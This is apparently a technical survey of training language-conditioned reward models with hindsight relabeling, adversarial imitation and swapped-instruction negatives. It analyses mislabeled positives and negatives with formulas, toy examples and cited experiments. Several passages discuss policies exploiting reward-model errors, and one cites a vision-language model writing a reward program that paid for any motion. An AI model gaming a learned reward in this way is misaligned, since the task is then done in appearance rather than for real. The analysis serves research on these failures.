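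Without relabeling, the rates were 1% and 2%, as expected with no demonstrations or relabeled attempts to serve as positives. Relabeled positives work well here without extra remedies. The instructions are coordinates, which have no style for the discriminator to recognize. The discriminator could still use location as a clue if an untrained arm mostly reaches points near where it starts, but this clue should become less useful as the arm learns to reach more places.

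In *Language as a Cognitive Tool to Imagine Goals in Curiosity-Driven Exploration*, Colas, Karch and colleagues (2020) label each attempt against every instruction the agent knows. The agent acts in a two-dimensional world, where it can grasp objects and grow animals and plants. After each attempt, a program describes everything of interest that the agent achieved. These descriptions are positives for the reward model, and all other known instructions are negatives. The same instruction is therefore a positive for some attempts and a negative for others.

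This requires the program to list every true description, because any it leaves out would become a false negative. Colas and colleagues also tried giving only one true and one false description per attempt, which avoids the problem but provides much less data. The agent could still learn, but it did worse on new instructions.

### A reward of 1 or a score

If the policy also trains on relabeled attempts, they again need either a fixed reward of 1 or a new score, which here has to come from the current reward model instead of the environment's true reward function.

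Suppose the robot always puts either the red ball or the blue ball in the box, and initially picks each half the time regardless of the command. The generator always describes the blue ball correctly but calls the red ball blue 30% of the time. In 100 attempts, it writes "put the blue ball in the box" for all 50 attempts with the blue ball and for 15 with the red one. About 23% of the positives for that instruction (15 of 65) are wrong. With a fixed reward of 1, the policy gets the same reward for wrong examples as for right ones.

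A reward model can do better because it also trains on negatives. Half of the attempts commanded with B put the red ball in the box, so the ideal score under B is 0.23/(0.23 + 0.5), or 0.32, for the red ball and 0.77/(0.77 + 0.5), or 0.61, for the blue ball. Scoring the copies therefore favors the right ball, even though the data still contains the generator's mistakes.

The reward model's score isn't an independent check on a relabeled pair, because the model was trained on that pair as a positive. It can reject a wrong label only if other examples contradict it. Any shortcut the reward model has learned also carries over into its scores, as in the test where the success rate fell to 10.1%. A fixed reward avoids these shortcuts and doesn't depend on a reward model that has barely begun to train.

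A fixed reward makes most sense when the relabeling guarantees that the attempt met the new goal. *Unsupervised Control through Non-Parametric Discriminative Rewards* (Warde-Farley, Van de Wiele and colleagues, 2018) introduces DISCERN, a method in which the goal is an image. For example, an agent playing an Atari game has to make the screen match an earlier frame. The reward model learns to pick out the intended goal from a set of decoys, given only the last image of the attempt. The reward is the similarity between the last image and the goal in the model's learned representation, with negative values set to zero.

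With some probability, DISCERN replaces the goal with an image from the last few steps of the attempt and sets the reward to 1. It trains both the policy and the reward model on this relabeled copy, and scores all other attempts with the learned reward. The new goal is an image the agent saw, so there is no generated description that could be wrong. The decoys are also images from past attempts, so they are the same kind of input as the relabeled goals.

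In two Atari games, DISCERN reached a large fraction of its goals. Several alternatives used the same relabeling with other rewards, such as pixel similarity, and none reached goals reliably. The fixed reward for relabeled attempts evidently couldn't make up for a poor reward on the other attempts.

The two kinds of reward can also be combined. Ding, Phielipp and colleagues (2019), in *Goal-conditioned Imitation Learning*, use

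reward = (1 − δ) × [goal reached] + δ × log D

The bracket is 1 if the agent reached the goal and 0 otherwise. The weight δ shrinks during training, so the discriminator guides early training but doesn't limit how good the agent can become. The bracket requires an exact test of whether the agent has reached its goal, which is available for goals given as positions but usually not for goals given as sentences.

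Scoring also works for instructions that nobody has used as a label. Colas and colleagues' agent invents new instructions by recombining words from old ones. It had learned to grow animals by bringing them food or water, and when it first tried to grow plants, it brought each equally often. Plants grow only with water. The reward model had never trained on growing plants, but it gave a reward only when the plant grew, so the agent gradually learned to bring water more often.

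### How mistakes go around the loop

A mistake by the generator gives the reward model an incorrect positive example. This changes the reward and therefore what the policy does, and the policy's new attempts then go back to the generator.

In the ball example, adversarial training pushes the policy to behave like the positives, because the discriminator can't distinguish attempts that match them. If 23% of the positives for B involve the red ball, the policy learns to pick the red ball 23% of the time when given B. It still always picks the red ball when given A, since every positive for A is correct. If both commands are equally common, about 62% of all attempts now involve the red ball. The generator therefore has more red balls to mislabel as blue, and 32% of the new positives for B are wrong.

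If each round continues until the policy matches the positives, the share of wrong positives settles at 43%, nearly twice the original share, even though the generator hasn't become any worse. If the generator called the red ball blue half of the time, the robot would end up always picking the red ball, whatever the instruction.

Using the agent's own attempts as negatives can't prevent this. Every attempt is labeled negative for the instruction the agent was given, whether it succeeded or failed, so the discriminator can learn from these negatives what the policy does but not which attempts were correct. They push the policy toward the positives, including the mislabeled ones.

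Correct demonstrations limit the damage. If they make up half of the positives for each instruction, the robot picks the wrong ball under B 14% of the time instead of 43%. With a generator that calls the red ball blue half of the time, the figure is 22% instead of 100%. Zhou and Small's practice of drawing half of the positives from demonstrations therefore limits these errors as well as adding data, although some of their demonstrations' instructions also come from the generator.

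Their generator stays fixed while the agent trains, which keeps the loop from getting longer. A generator that kept learning from the agent's successes, as in *HIGhER*, would also learn the reward model's mistakes if that model were used to label the successes.

Relabeling can reinforce bad behavior even when every label is correct. In *Autonomous Learning From Success and Failure*, Zhang, Wurzberger and colleagues (2025) briefly trained an agent to always go right, then gave it goals in all directions. Agents trained only to imitate relabeled attempts never recovered. Each attempt ended somewhere on the right, so relabeling made it a success for a goal on the right, and the agent learned to go right again.

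The quality of the attempts matters too. In another experiment, Zhou and Small used a policy that ignores instructions but moves like the demonstrations to explore buildings for which they had no human instructions. They generated instructions for 15,000 of its routes and treated them as demonstrations. Further training on these raised the success rate in those buildings from 35.7% to 49.1%. With the same number of routes from random exploration, the success rate was 34.7%. The generator may describe random routes less accurately, and even when the description is right, a random route is a poor example of how to follow directions.

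### Signals from outside the loop

Breaking the loop requires information from outside the generator, the reward model and the policy, such as human demonstrations or a simulator's or a person's judgments of some attempts. A checker that makes different mistakes from the generator also helps, because it increases the share of positives that are correct.

Zhang, Wurzberger and colleagues found a source of extra signal that needs no human labels. They train a similarity function on pairs of observations, labeling a pair as close if the agent saw both within a few steps of each other. The function then estimates how close the end of an attempt is to its original goal. Because the labels come from the order of events, a relabeler's mistakes can't affect them. With this extra signal, the agent that had learned to go right recovered almost completely. However, the method requires the goal to be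 an observation rather than an instruction like "put a ball in the box".

Testing the reward model on attempts that people have labeled can at least reveal when it is drifting. In simulated robot tasks, *RoboReward* reports a correlation of 0.83 between a reward model's accuracy on held-out attempts and the performance of the policy trained with it. Its benchmark for real robots contains 2,831 attempts with human-verified scores. The test attempts have to include the kinds of mistakes the current policy makes, or the reward model can score well while still rewarding those mistakes.

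Pretrained vision-language models have their own weaknesses as a cheap substitute for human judges. *D&A* (2026) describes asking GPT-5.3 to score a video for "unfolding the shirt" when the robot in it was folding one. The model wrote a program that rewarded differences between successive frames, so any motion would have earned a reward.

Wording can also mislead these models. *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)* (2026) keeps the video the same and paraphrases the instruction, which sometimes changes the verdict from failure to success. Zhou and Small's shortcut is a different problem, but it also makes the reward depend on how the instruction is phrased instead of on what the robot did.

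Using the generator itself as the judge doesn't solve the problem either. In principle, the generator should give a high probability to an instruction that fits the attempt. *TOPReward* (2026) scored robot videos by the probability a pretrained model gives to the instruction, and found that this worked less well than having the model judge whether the robot had completed the task. The suggested reason is that the model gives a high probability to the names of visible objects. If the instruction is "peel the apple" and the video shows an apple, the word "apple" becomes likely whether or not the robot peels it.

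### Recent reward models

Few papers from 2025 or 2026 train a language-conditioned reward model on relabeled failures. Xu and colleagues train the policy on relabeled failures, and they use a vision-language model to score attempts without training it on them. *AgentHER* turns failures into demonstrations, and Kirtania and colleagues turn them into written advice.

Recent robot reward models mostly start from successes. *RoboReward* calls its approach "inverse-HER" because it relabels successes as failures. Large robot datasets consist mainly of successful demonstrations, so they lack negatives, whereas an agent learning by trial and error usually lacks positives. *ReWiND* (2025) has a language model write five to ten additional instructions for each demonstrated task, much like Zhou and Small's extra instructions, and creates failures by playing part of a video backward. *RynnValue* (2026)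 gives 10% of its training samples an instruction from another attempt and labels them as mismatches. These instructions also appear with their original attempts, so the same instructions occur in both matched and mismatched samples.

Some evidence suggests that these models lack what relabeled failures could provide. *CriticHack* (2026) examines Robometer, the learned reward model that Xu and colleagues compared with their method, on 3,584 attempts to open a particular drawer. When the instruction was changed to "pick up the cup", all the scores collapsed, so Robometer did respond to the type of task. But when the instruction named the other drawer, scores rose for attempts that had opened the originally requested drawer and barely changed for attempts that had opened the newly named one.

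*CriticHack* also measures whether the difference between an attempt's scores under the two instructions separates successes from attempts on the wrong drawer. The result was 0.19, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance, so the difference tended to rank attempts on the wrong drawer above successes. The suggested remedy is training data in which a robot performs the same action on a different object. A relabeled failure such as τ1 provides this, since its video is a positive when paired with B and a negative when paired with A. There seems to be no published test of whether adding such pairs would fix Robometer.

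## The agent's own successes counted as negatives

Relabeling can supply correct positives, but training a reward model also requires correct negatives. Adversarial reward learning treats the agent's successes as negatives along with its failures, so the share of mislabeled negatives grows as the agent improves.

Suppose a robot learns A, "put the red ball in the box", from demonstrations that all succeed. Let α be the share of the robot's own attempts that succeed, and suppose these successes look just like the demonstrations. If a particular way of succeeding has density S among the demonstrations, it has density αS among the attempts. The ideal output for it is therefore

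D* = S / (S + αS) = 1 / (1 + α)

Failures never occur among the demonstrations, so their ideal output is 0.

| α | Ideal output on a success | Reward for a success, −log(1 − D) | Accuracy of the ideal reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.91 | 2.40 | 95% |
| 0.5 | 0.67 | 1.10 | 75% |
| 0.9 | 0.53 | 0.75 | 55% |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.69 | 50% |

The accuracy is the share of demonstrations and attempts that the ideal reward model classifies according to their labels. It equals 1 − α/2 because the model classifies every successful attempt as a demonstration.

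The ideal reward model still ranks every success above every failure, so a policy trained on its output would learn to succeed. But the margin between successes and failures shrinks, while a real network's errors don't shrink with it. An algorithm like GRPO, which divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, would restore the margin but enlarge the errors by the same factor.

### Irrelevant differences

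Real networks also depart from the ideal in a more harmful way. If successful attempts and demonstrations have different labels, a network can reduce its training loss by learning any other difference between them.

In *Task-Relevant Adversarial Imitation Learning*, Żołna, Reed and colleagues (2019) trained a simulated robot arm to lift a red block with two other blocks nearby. The discriminator reached perfect accuracy by memorizing where the blocks started in all 100 demonstrations. The robot's attempts started from other positions, so the discriminator could reject them whether or not the robot lifted the red block. When the researchers started the training attempts from the positions in the demonstrations, the robot performed much better.

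The accuracy formula gives a simple check for this problem. If half of the attempts succeed, a discriminator that uses only success would be right 75% of the time, so one that is right 99% of the time must be using something else. Low accuracy alone isn't reassuring, however. *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) applies adversarial training to language models and treats an accuracy near 50% as meaningful only if the policy also gets better at the task.

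Żołna, Reed and colleagues use two remedies. The first uses the opening frames of demonstrations and attempts, which contain little or no task behavior. A discriminator that can tell these frames apart must be using irrelevant features, so the method trains it not to distinguish them. The second, called actor early stopping, ends an attempt once its score has stayed above the attempt's median for ten consecutive steps. This keeps most successful states out of the negatives. With the extra blocks present, the robot earned a reward of about 180 out of 200 with both remedies and about 30 with early stopping alone.

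Another option is to limit the discriminator's inputs. *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (2026) still counts all of a language model's samples as negatives, but its discriminator receives only eight features of a response, such as its helpfulness score, topic and length. The discriminator can't memorize individual demonstrations from these features, although length could still be an irrelevant clue.

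### Discarding the highest-scored negatives

Bahdanau and colleagues address false negatives in AGILE (adversarial goal-induced learning from examples). The reward model receives an instruction and a single state. Its positive examples are goal states, which satisfy their instruction, and its negative examples are states the agent visited, paired with the instructions it was given. α is the share of states in the agent's memory that are goal states.

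The policy gets a reward of 1 if the reward model's output is above 0.5 and 0 otherwise. This threshold removes part of the problem, since the ideal output on a success stays above 0.5 until α reaches 1. But at α = 0.9 the ideal output is only 0.53, so a small error can turn the reward into 0.

AGILE therefore ranks the candidate negatives by the reward model's output and trains on only the lowest-scored share, ρ, discarding the rest as probable successes. In preliminary experiments, keeping all the candidates (ρ = 100%) prevented the model from learning the reward properly.

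The main test had 990 instructions about blocks on a five-by-five grid, such as putting a red circle directly above a blue square. AGILE achieved its best success rate, 99.5%, with ρ = 25%. An agent trained on the true reward, and also trained to predict it, reached 99.9%. With larger values of ρ, AGILE learned faster at first, but its performance began to decline after 100 to 200 million steps, while it remained stable with ρ = 25%.

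A short calculation suggests why the decline came late. If the ranking is perfect, discarding the top 75% of the memory removes every goal state unless goal states make up more than 75% of it, and the same holds for 50%. An agent that reaches its goal after 10 of an episode's 30 steps and stays there spends two thirds of its time in goal states. With ρ = 25%, none of these states would remain among the negatives, but with ρ = 50%, they would make up a third of the negatives.

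According to the formula, false negatives should lower the scores of successes, but Bahdanau and colleagues found that when ρ was too large, the reward model increasingly rewarded states that were not goals. This may be because real failures had become rare among the negatives, so the model had fewer examples of what to reject.

Discarding negatives also removes useful examples, because the highest-scored ones include near misses. For instruction A, a reasonable reward model scores τ1, in which the robot boxes the wrong ball, above τ4, in which it does nothing. The filter therefore discards τ1 first, although τ1 would teach the model more about what "red" means. Early in training almost nothing succeeds, so a filter with ρ = 25% discards three quarters of the failures, including all the hardest ones. This would explain why larger values of ρ gave a faster start.

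The filter also makes own-instruction negatives less effective at stopping the policy from exploiting the reward model's mistakes. If the policy finds a useless state that scores highly, a filter with ρ = 25% can keep removing that state from the negatives until the state makes up more than 75% of the memory. This evidently didn't ruin the grid experiments, where the reward model's accuracy peaked at 99.5%, but the risk could be greater with camera images, which give a policy more ways to get high scores for useless states.

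### Treating attempts as a mixture

In *Positive-Unlabeled Reward Learning*, Xu and Denil (2019) treat the agent's attempts as an unlabeled mixture of successes and failures. They correct the loss to account for the successes without identifying which attempts succeeded.

Let η be the assumed share of successes, E₊ the average over demonstrations and E_A the average over attempts. If the agent's successes resemble the demonstrations, they contribute η E₊( −log(1 − D) ) to the average negative loss over the attempts. Subtracting this amount leaves the loss on the failures alone. The full loss is

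L = η E₊( −log D ) + max( −β, E_A( −log(1 − D) ) − η E₊( −log(1 − D) ) )

The true loss on the failures can't be negative, but a large network can overfit until the estimate of that loss is negative. Because of the maximum, lowering the estimate below −β doesn't reduce the training loss any further, where β is zero or a small positive number.

The method needs to know α, since η should equal it. Xu and Denil point out that η should therefore rise as the policy improves, but they choose one value by trial and error and keep it fixed. Setting the derivative of the loss to zero, as before, gives the effect of a wrong choice. When η is less than α, the ideal output on a success is

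D* = η / α

With η = 0.5, this is 1 when half of the attempts succeed, 0.67 when three quarters succeed, and 0.5 when all of them do. The ordinary loss gives 0.67, 0.57 and 0.5 in the same cases. The correction therefore helps most when η equals α, and it doesn't help when the agent always succeeds. In practice α rises slowly, because the memory also contains old failures. If η is greater than α, the loss subtracts too much and trains the network too weakly to reject attempts.

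The experiments support this. On a task in which a simulated arm had to lift a toy banana, the discriminator classified everything as failure when η was low and everything as success when it was high. At the best value, 0.5, the arm performed nearly as well as the expert and learned faster than with ordinary adversarial training. On a harder stacking task, it also did much better than with ordinary training, though not perfectly.

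Xu and Denil also tested the discriminators on demonstrations they had held out of training. The ordinary discriminator kept accepting its training demonstrations but accepted fewer and fewer of the held-out ones, so it was recognizing particular recordings instead of success. The corrected discriminator accepted all the training and held-out demonstrations.

*What Matters for Adversarial Imitation Learning?* (2021) found that the corrected loss was sensitive to the discriminator's learning rate. The loss worked best when that rate was 100 to 300 times lower than the policy's best rate, perhaps because slow training itself limits overfitting. *Unlabeled Imperfect Demonstrations in Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2023) argues that the method fails when some demonstrations are bad, because the agent still imitates all of them equally. The same objection applies to relabeled positives, some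 of which have the wrong instruction.

A fixed η is easier to justify when the attempts are a fixed dataset, since α then doesn't change. *Offline Learning from Demonstrations and Unlabeled Experience* (2020) uses the loss on such a dataset, with η = 0.5 throughout. *A Simple Solution for Offline Imitation from Observations and Examples* (2023) combines the two remedies. It first trains a discriminator with a corrected loss to find safe negatives, then uses those negatives to train the final discriminator. Its results depended little on the assumed share of positives.

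### Allowing a tie

A newer remedy for language models changes the reward model's task. In *Escaping the Verifier*, Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov (2025) give a critic two answers to the same question, one from an expert and one from the policy, and train it to pick the expert's answer or declare a tie.

In the math experiments, the critic gets a reward of 1 for picking the expert's answer and 0.55 for a tie, so a tie has the higher expected reward when the critic's chance of picking correctly is below 55%. The policy gets 1 if the critic picks its answer as the expert's and 0.6 for a tie. An answer as good as the expert's can therefore get a steady 0.6, instead of the random 0 or 1 it would get if the critic had to choose. After about 150 training steps, the critic chose a tie around 70% of the time.

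A 1.5-billion-parameter model trained this way was right 41.3% of the time on a set of math problems. It scored 38.6% without the tie option and 36.9% with a critic that judged one answer at a time. The 2.7-point gain from the tie option is only a little larger than the uncertainty in each score, about 1.9 points. Training with a program that checked the answers gave 50.9%, so comparing answers closes only part of the gap between a learned reward and a true one.

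### One pair with both labels

Relabeling can put the same success among both the positives and the negatives. Suppose the robot is told to "put the blue ball in the box" and does so. Adversarial training adds the attempt as a negative for that instruction. The relabeler then describes the attempt as "place the blue ball inside the box", which adds it as a positive. The two instructions mean the same thing, so in effect the same instruction and attempt are labeled both positive and negative. This can happen in Zhou and Small's algorithm, which relabels attempts without knowing which of them succeeded.

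No experiment seems to isolate these pairs, so the analysis below is based on D*. Let r be the share of the positives for B that are relabeled successes; the rest are demonstrations. Suppose the reward model treats paraphrases as the same instruction.

If the robot's successes look just like the demonstrations, relabeling doesn't change the ideal output. A success has density S among the positives for any r, and αS among the negatives, so the output is still 1/(1 + α). Relabeling adds more contradictory labels but no information.

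The result is different if the robot's successes are recognizable. Perhaps the demonstrator always reaches from the left and the robot from the right. Without relabeling, the robot's successes occur only among the negatives, so their ideal output is 0, the same as for failures. The ranking that survived in the earlier calculation is gone. With relabeling, the output on these successes becomes

D* = r / (r + α)

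If half of the positives are relabeled successes, the output is 0.83 at α = 0.1, 0.5 at α = 0.5 and 0.33 at α = 1. Failures still score 0, so the robot can again earn more by succeeding. The contradictory label helps here because it is the only evidence that reaching from the right is acceptable. AGILE's threshold would cancel this benefit once α exceeded r, because the output would then be below 0.5.

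*AIRL-S* (Jin, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) comes close to this case without rewriting any instructions. It trains a reward model for a language model's reasoning steps. The positives are mostly the model's own solutions with correct final answers, and the negatives are all of its current solutions, so a correct solution can appear on both sides. Because r is close to 1, the formula gives about 1/(1 + α), although it applies only roughly to single steps. The reward model can also rely less on differences between an expert's style and the policy's. The trained policy averaged 57.5% on eight benchmarks, compared with 48.9% for the original model, but it also trained directly on whether its answers were correct, so the gain can't be attributed to the learned reward alone.

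A few contradictory labels do little harm. In *End-to-End Robotic Reinforcement Learning without Reward Engineering* (Singh, Yang and colleagues, 2019), a robot periodically shows a person the image that its reward model scores highest and asks whether it shows a success. A confirmed image joins the positives but also stays in the memory that supplies the negatives. The task of pushing a mug onto a coaster had 80 initial positives, at most 25 confirmed ones, and about 6,200 images in memory by the end. If training samples positives and negatives equally, a confirmed image is drawn as a positive about 59 times as often as it is drawn as a negative, so the reward model's ideal output for it is 0.98. That output would be much lower only if many other images in memory showed the same success.

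With the questions, the robot succeeded in all ten trials on each of three tasks. Without them, its success rate was 0% at pushing the mug, 100% at draping a cloth and 60% at shelving a book. Confirmed successes therefore seem well worth adding to the positives, even if they also stay in the negatives.

Relabeling helps less if the reward model scores paraphrases differently. It can then fit both labels for the same attempt by giving a high score to "place the blue ball inside the box" and a low score to its paraphrase B. A policy given B as its command would not benefit from the relabeled positive.

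The most harmful combination is false negatives together with wrong relabeled positives. Suppose that 10% of the positives for B show the red ball going into the box, and that this is also the robot's only way of failing. The ideal outputs are

- 0.9 / (0.9 + α) for the blue ball
- 0.1 / (0.1 + 1 − α) for the red ball

At α = 0.5 these are 0.64 and 0.17, so the right ball scores higher. At α = 0.9 both are 0.5. At α = 0.95 they are 0.49 and 0.67, so the reward model scores the wrong ball higher. If the negatives contained no successes, the outputs would be 1 and 0.09. Wrong positives alone would therefore leave the right ball ahead. False negatives alone also leave it ahead when successes and demonstrations look alike. But the two errors together can reverse the ranking once the robot is good enough.

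A relabeling system could reduce this risk by also checking each attempt against its original command and dropping the negative if the checker accepts the pair. AGILE's filter works the same way, but uses the reward model's own score instead of a separate checker. The checker in the earlier example accepts 90% of correct pairs and 20% of wrong ones. If half of the attempts succeed, filtering with it would cut the share of false negatives from 50% to 11% and raise the ideal output on a success from 0.67 to 0.90. If 90% succeed, the share would still be 53% after filtering, and the ideal output would be 0.65. The checker would also remove a fifth of the real failures, and many of these would probably be near misses.

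### When success can be checked

The problem disappears if a trusted signal shows which attempts succeeded. Training can then remove the successes from the negatives or move them to the positives. Either way, α among the negatives is 0, and the ideal output is 1 for every success that resembles a positive. Żołna, Saharia and colleagues used a simulator's true reward only to filter in this way, and the agent improved greatly. Jin and colleagues could do the same with the answer check that selects their positives, but they leave correct solutions among the negatives.

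People can provide the signal when no program can. *SERL* (2024), a software suite for training physical robots, lets users either label positives and negatives by hand or count every state the policy visits as a negative. Labeling a random sample of a hundred attempts gives an estimate of α to within about ten percentage points, which is enough to choose a reasonable η or ρ and to update it as the policy improves.

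A learned reward can help even when an engineer can check every attempt, because a true reward that arrives only on success can be too rare to learn from, while a learned one can score every step. In experiments by Żołna, Reed and colleagues, an agent with the true reward and the demonstrations solved only one of four manipulation tasks, while an agent with their learned reward solved all four. Early stopping worked best when the true reward triggered it, so a signal too sparse to train the policy could still keep successes out of the negatives.

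## Negatives made by swapping instructions

A swapped negative pairs an attempt with an instruction from a different attempt, so its label doesn't depend on whether the agent followed the original instruction. If a robot is told to "put the red ball in the box" and succeeds, pairing that attempt with "put the blue ball in the box" still gives a correct negative. The risk is that the attempt happens to satisfy the new instruction too, which would make the negative label wrong.

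### How much the agent's successes hurt

Żołna, Saharia and colleagues tested swapping in BabyAI, a grid world in which the agent sees only the 7-by-7 cells in front of it. Three of the levels they used have many different instructions. In GoToLocal, the agent goes to an object ("go to the yellow key"). In PickupLoc, the instruction can also locate the object relative to the agent's starting position. In PutNextLocal, the agent puts one object next to another. The discriminator takes the whole attempt as input, and the policy gets its reward only at the end, when it takes a "done" action.

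Plain imitation needed 125,000 demonstrations to pass a 99% success rate on GoToLocal, 354,000 on PickupLoc and 250,000 on PutNextLocal. The researchers then tested each method on the full set for each task, an eighth of it and a sixty-fourth of it.

The first step was a diagnostic called oracle filtering, which uses the simulator's true reward to delete successful attempts from the negatives. The policy still trains only on the discriminator's reward, so any improvement must come from removing the false negatives. With a sixty-fourth of the demonstrations, filtering raised the success rate on GoToLocal from 52.3% to 99.5%. On a level with a single instruction, "go to the red ball", it raised the rate from 78.5% to 99.7%.

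Żołna and colleagues' results don't quite support their claim that filtering solved every level with an eighth of the demonstrations. The PutNextLocal level reached only 93.1% with an eighth and 97.4% with the full set.

### Swapping on demonstrations or on attempts

Oracle filtering can't be the solution because it requires the true reward, which the discriminator is supposed to replace. Swapping creates negatives without the true reward by collecting all the distinct instructions in the demonstrations and giving each attempt a random one other than its own. The positives are always demonstrations with their correct instructions, but the negatives can come from two sources.

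If the negatives are demonstrations with swapped instructions, the discriminator never trains on the agent's behavior. Its scores for that behavior may be inaccurate, and the policy can exploit the errors. To address this, the researchers add a second discriminator that learns to tell the agent's attempts from demonstrations, with the same blank instruction given for all of them. This second discriminator rewards the agent for behaving like the expert on some task, not necessarily the instructed one. But it counts the agent's successes as negatives, so part of the original problem returns.

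If the negatives are the agent's attempts paired with swapped instructions, the discriminator may be able to recognize a swap from the first image. For example, an instruction to go to a green box doesn't match a room without one, whatever the agent does there. An auxiliary discriminator called the "done detector" is meant to address this weakness. Its positives are complete demonstrations and its negatives are the same demonstrations cut short, all with their correct instructions, so it can only separate them by whether the agent has finished.

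The policy's reward is the average of the rewards from the discriminators in use. Each cell below gives the success rates (%) with all, 1/8 and 1/64 of the demonstrations.

| Method | GoToLocal | PickupLoc | PutNextLocal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain imitation | 99.9 / 90.8 / 67.3 | 100 / 95.9 / 65.2 | 99.9 / 77.9 / 26.8 |
| Own-instruction negatives | 98.7 / 86.6 / 52.3 | 98.2 / 90.4 / 60.4 | 94.9 / 80.8 / 26.9 |
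| The same with oracle filtering | 99.7 / 99.5 / 99.5 | 99.5 / 99.5 / 98.2 | 97.4 / 93.1 / 66.7 |
| Swaps on attempts | 99.5 / 99.6 / 90.3 | 99.5 / 99.0 / 89.5 | 99.1 / 99.1 / 91.4 |
| Swaps on attempts, done detector | 99.8 / 99.7 / 98.9 | 99.3 / 99.2 / 96.5 | 99.3 / 99.6 / 98.2 |
| Swaps on attempts, blank instruction | 99.7 / 99.2 / 64.2 | 99.4 / 99.0 / 85.3 | 99.5 / 98.9 / 59.4 |
| Swaps on demonstrations | 99.4 / 99.4 / 89.0 | 94.6 / 87.3 / 72.5 | 53.1 / 97.9 / 91.0 |
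| Swaps on demonstrations, done detector | 99.7 / 99.7 / 99.4 | 96.7 / 95.8 / 93.1 | 99.6 / 99.0 / 96.9 |
| Swaps on demonstrations, blank instruction | 99.8 / 99.7 / 94.5 | 94.1 / 94.4 / 88.9 | 78.5 / 83.3 / 37.6 |

Negatives made by swapping the instructions on attempts worked better than own-instruction negatives on every level and with every set of demonstrations. Adding the done detector helped most when demonstrations were scarce. On PutNextLocal, swapped negatives with the done detector beat oracle filtering, by more than 30 points with the smallest set of demonstrations, possibly because filtering leaves few negatives as the agent improves, while every attempt can supply a swapped one.

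Swaps on demonstrations were less reliable. On PutNextLocal, the success rate was 91.0% with the smallest set of demonstrations but 53.1% with the full set. This may be the exploitation the researchers feared, although each figure averages only three runs. The blank-instruction discriminator, their intended remedy, helped on PickupLoc with the two smaller sets. On PutNextLocal, it raised the success rate to 78.5% with the full set but lowered it with the smaller ones, to 37.6% with the smallest. The done detector was the better remedy here too.

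The done detector's negatives can't be false in BabyAI, because a demonstration ends when the task does. But Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) note in *Robometer* that operators sometimes keep recording for several frames after a robot has finished. Cutting off only those frames would leave a completed task labeled as unfinished, so the researchers inspect ten recordings from each data source to find where the task ends.

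### Where swaps were already false

Even in BabyAI, some swapped negatives are wrong. Spilsbury and Ilin (2022), in *Compositional Generalization in Grounded Language Learning via Induced Model Sparsity*, count 36 instructions in GoToLocal, which combine six colors, three object types, and either "go to a" or "go to the". Going to a red key satisfies both "go to a red key" and "go to the red key", so swapping one for the other wrongly labels the attempt a failure.

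If the agent reached the right object, one of the 35 other instructions is therefore also true, so a random swap is wrong 2.9% of the time. If it went to the wrong object, two of the 35 are true, one with each article, and a random swap is wrong 5.7% of the time. Swapping evidently works despite this much error, since it reached 99.8% on GoToLocal.

Spilsbury and Ilin noticed the resulting label noise in their discriminator, which learns partly by comparing two final states. For this comparison, they replaced cross-entropy with squared error, which was less sensitive to the noise. Squared error limits the penalty for confidently contradicting a wrong label, while cross-entropy does not.

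### The base rate of an instruction

GoToLocal's instructions are all specific and of one kind. Hindsight relabeling produces a less uniform pool, because each new instruction, even a very general one, can be swapped in.

Let b be an instruction's base rate, the share of attempts that satisfy it. If swaps pair the instruction with random attempts, a share b of its negatives is false. (The share is somewhat smaller if swaps skip attempts already labeled with that instruction.) The calculation for the agent's own successes then applies with b in place of α, so the ideal output on a true match is 1/(1 + b).

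| Instruction | b | Ideal output on a true match | Reward, −log(1 − D) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A specific instruction | 0.03 | 0.97 | 3.54 |
| A or B, "put the red (or blue) ball in the box" | 0.25 | 0.80 | 1.61 |
| C, "put a ball in the box" | 0.50 | 0.67 | 1.10 |
| D, "move something" | 0.75 | 0.57 | 0.85 |

The values of b for A to D come from the four attempts in the ball example. b depends on how general the instruction is and on what the agent spends its time doing, so unlike α, it doesn't automatically approach 1 as the agent improves.

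A policy following a single instruction can still learn from these scores, because true matches rank above failures. But scores for different instructions are no longer comparable. A perfect attempt at D gets about a quarter of the reward of a perfect attempt at the specific instruction. A system that kept only pairs scoring above 0.8 would reject every correct example of D.

### Entailment, paraphrase and side effects

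One instruction entails another if every attempt that satisfies the first also satisfies the second. A entails C, because putting the red ball in the box is a way of putting a ball in the box, and C entails D. Entailment runs in one direction, so the errors are concentrated in the general instructions. Giving C to an attempt labeled A always creates a false negative, while giving A to an attempt labeled C may create a correct one.

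In the instruction grammar that Colas and colleagues use, a single action can satisfy several instructions. An agent that grasps a blue cat satisfies "grasp blue cat", "grasp any cat", "grasp blue animal", "grasp any animal" and "grasp any blue thing". If their describer mentioned only one of these and the method inferred that the others were false, the grasp would produce at least four false negatives.

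When two instructions are paraphrases, an attempt that satisfies one also satisfies the other, so if they are swapped, both of the resulting negatives are mislabeled. Relabelers that produce varied wording, which is otherwise an advantage, create more of these mislabeled negatives.

An attempt can also satisfy two instructions when neither implies the other. For example, while putting the blue ball in the box, the robot might push the box against the wall and so also satisfy "Push the box to the wall."

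Suppose the relabeler writes B for τ1, D for τ2 and C for τ3, and finds nothing to write for τ4. All three descriptions are true. The pool now contains A, B, C and D, which gives 13 ways to pair an attempt with an instruction other than its hindsight instruction. Four of these pairs, or 31%, are false negatives, because τ1 also satisfies C and D, and τ3 also satisfies A and D. If the relabeler had written only B for τ1 and A for τ3, all six possible pairs would be correct negatives.

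Relabeling also helps the method avoid some false negatives. If attempt τ1 satisfies instruction B but nobody has described τ1 yet, a swap can pair the two as a negative with no sign of the error. Once the relabeler has written B for τ1, the method can exclude that pair.

The formula 1/(1 + b) assumes that the positives for an instruction are representative of all the attempts that satisfy it. This assumption fails if the relabeler tends to use specific wording. Suppose it always writes A when the red ball goes in the box and B when the blue one does, and writes C only for balls of other colors. A red ball in the box then appears under C only as a swapped negative, so its ideal output under C is 0 instead of 0.67. The reward model learns that "a ball" excludes red and blue ones. Giving each attempt several descriptions, from specific to general, would reduce this problem.

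Some reward models underrate attempts that exceed their instruction. *ProgressCompass* (2026) includes a test that keeps a robot video but deletes steps from the instruction, so the robot does everything asked and more, and the correct final score is 100. Earlier models' scores were off by 24.0 to 40.2 points on average, and ProgressCompass's by 15.8. This test and two others have only 15 examples in total, and the result doesn't establish that swapped negatives caused the errors.

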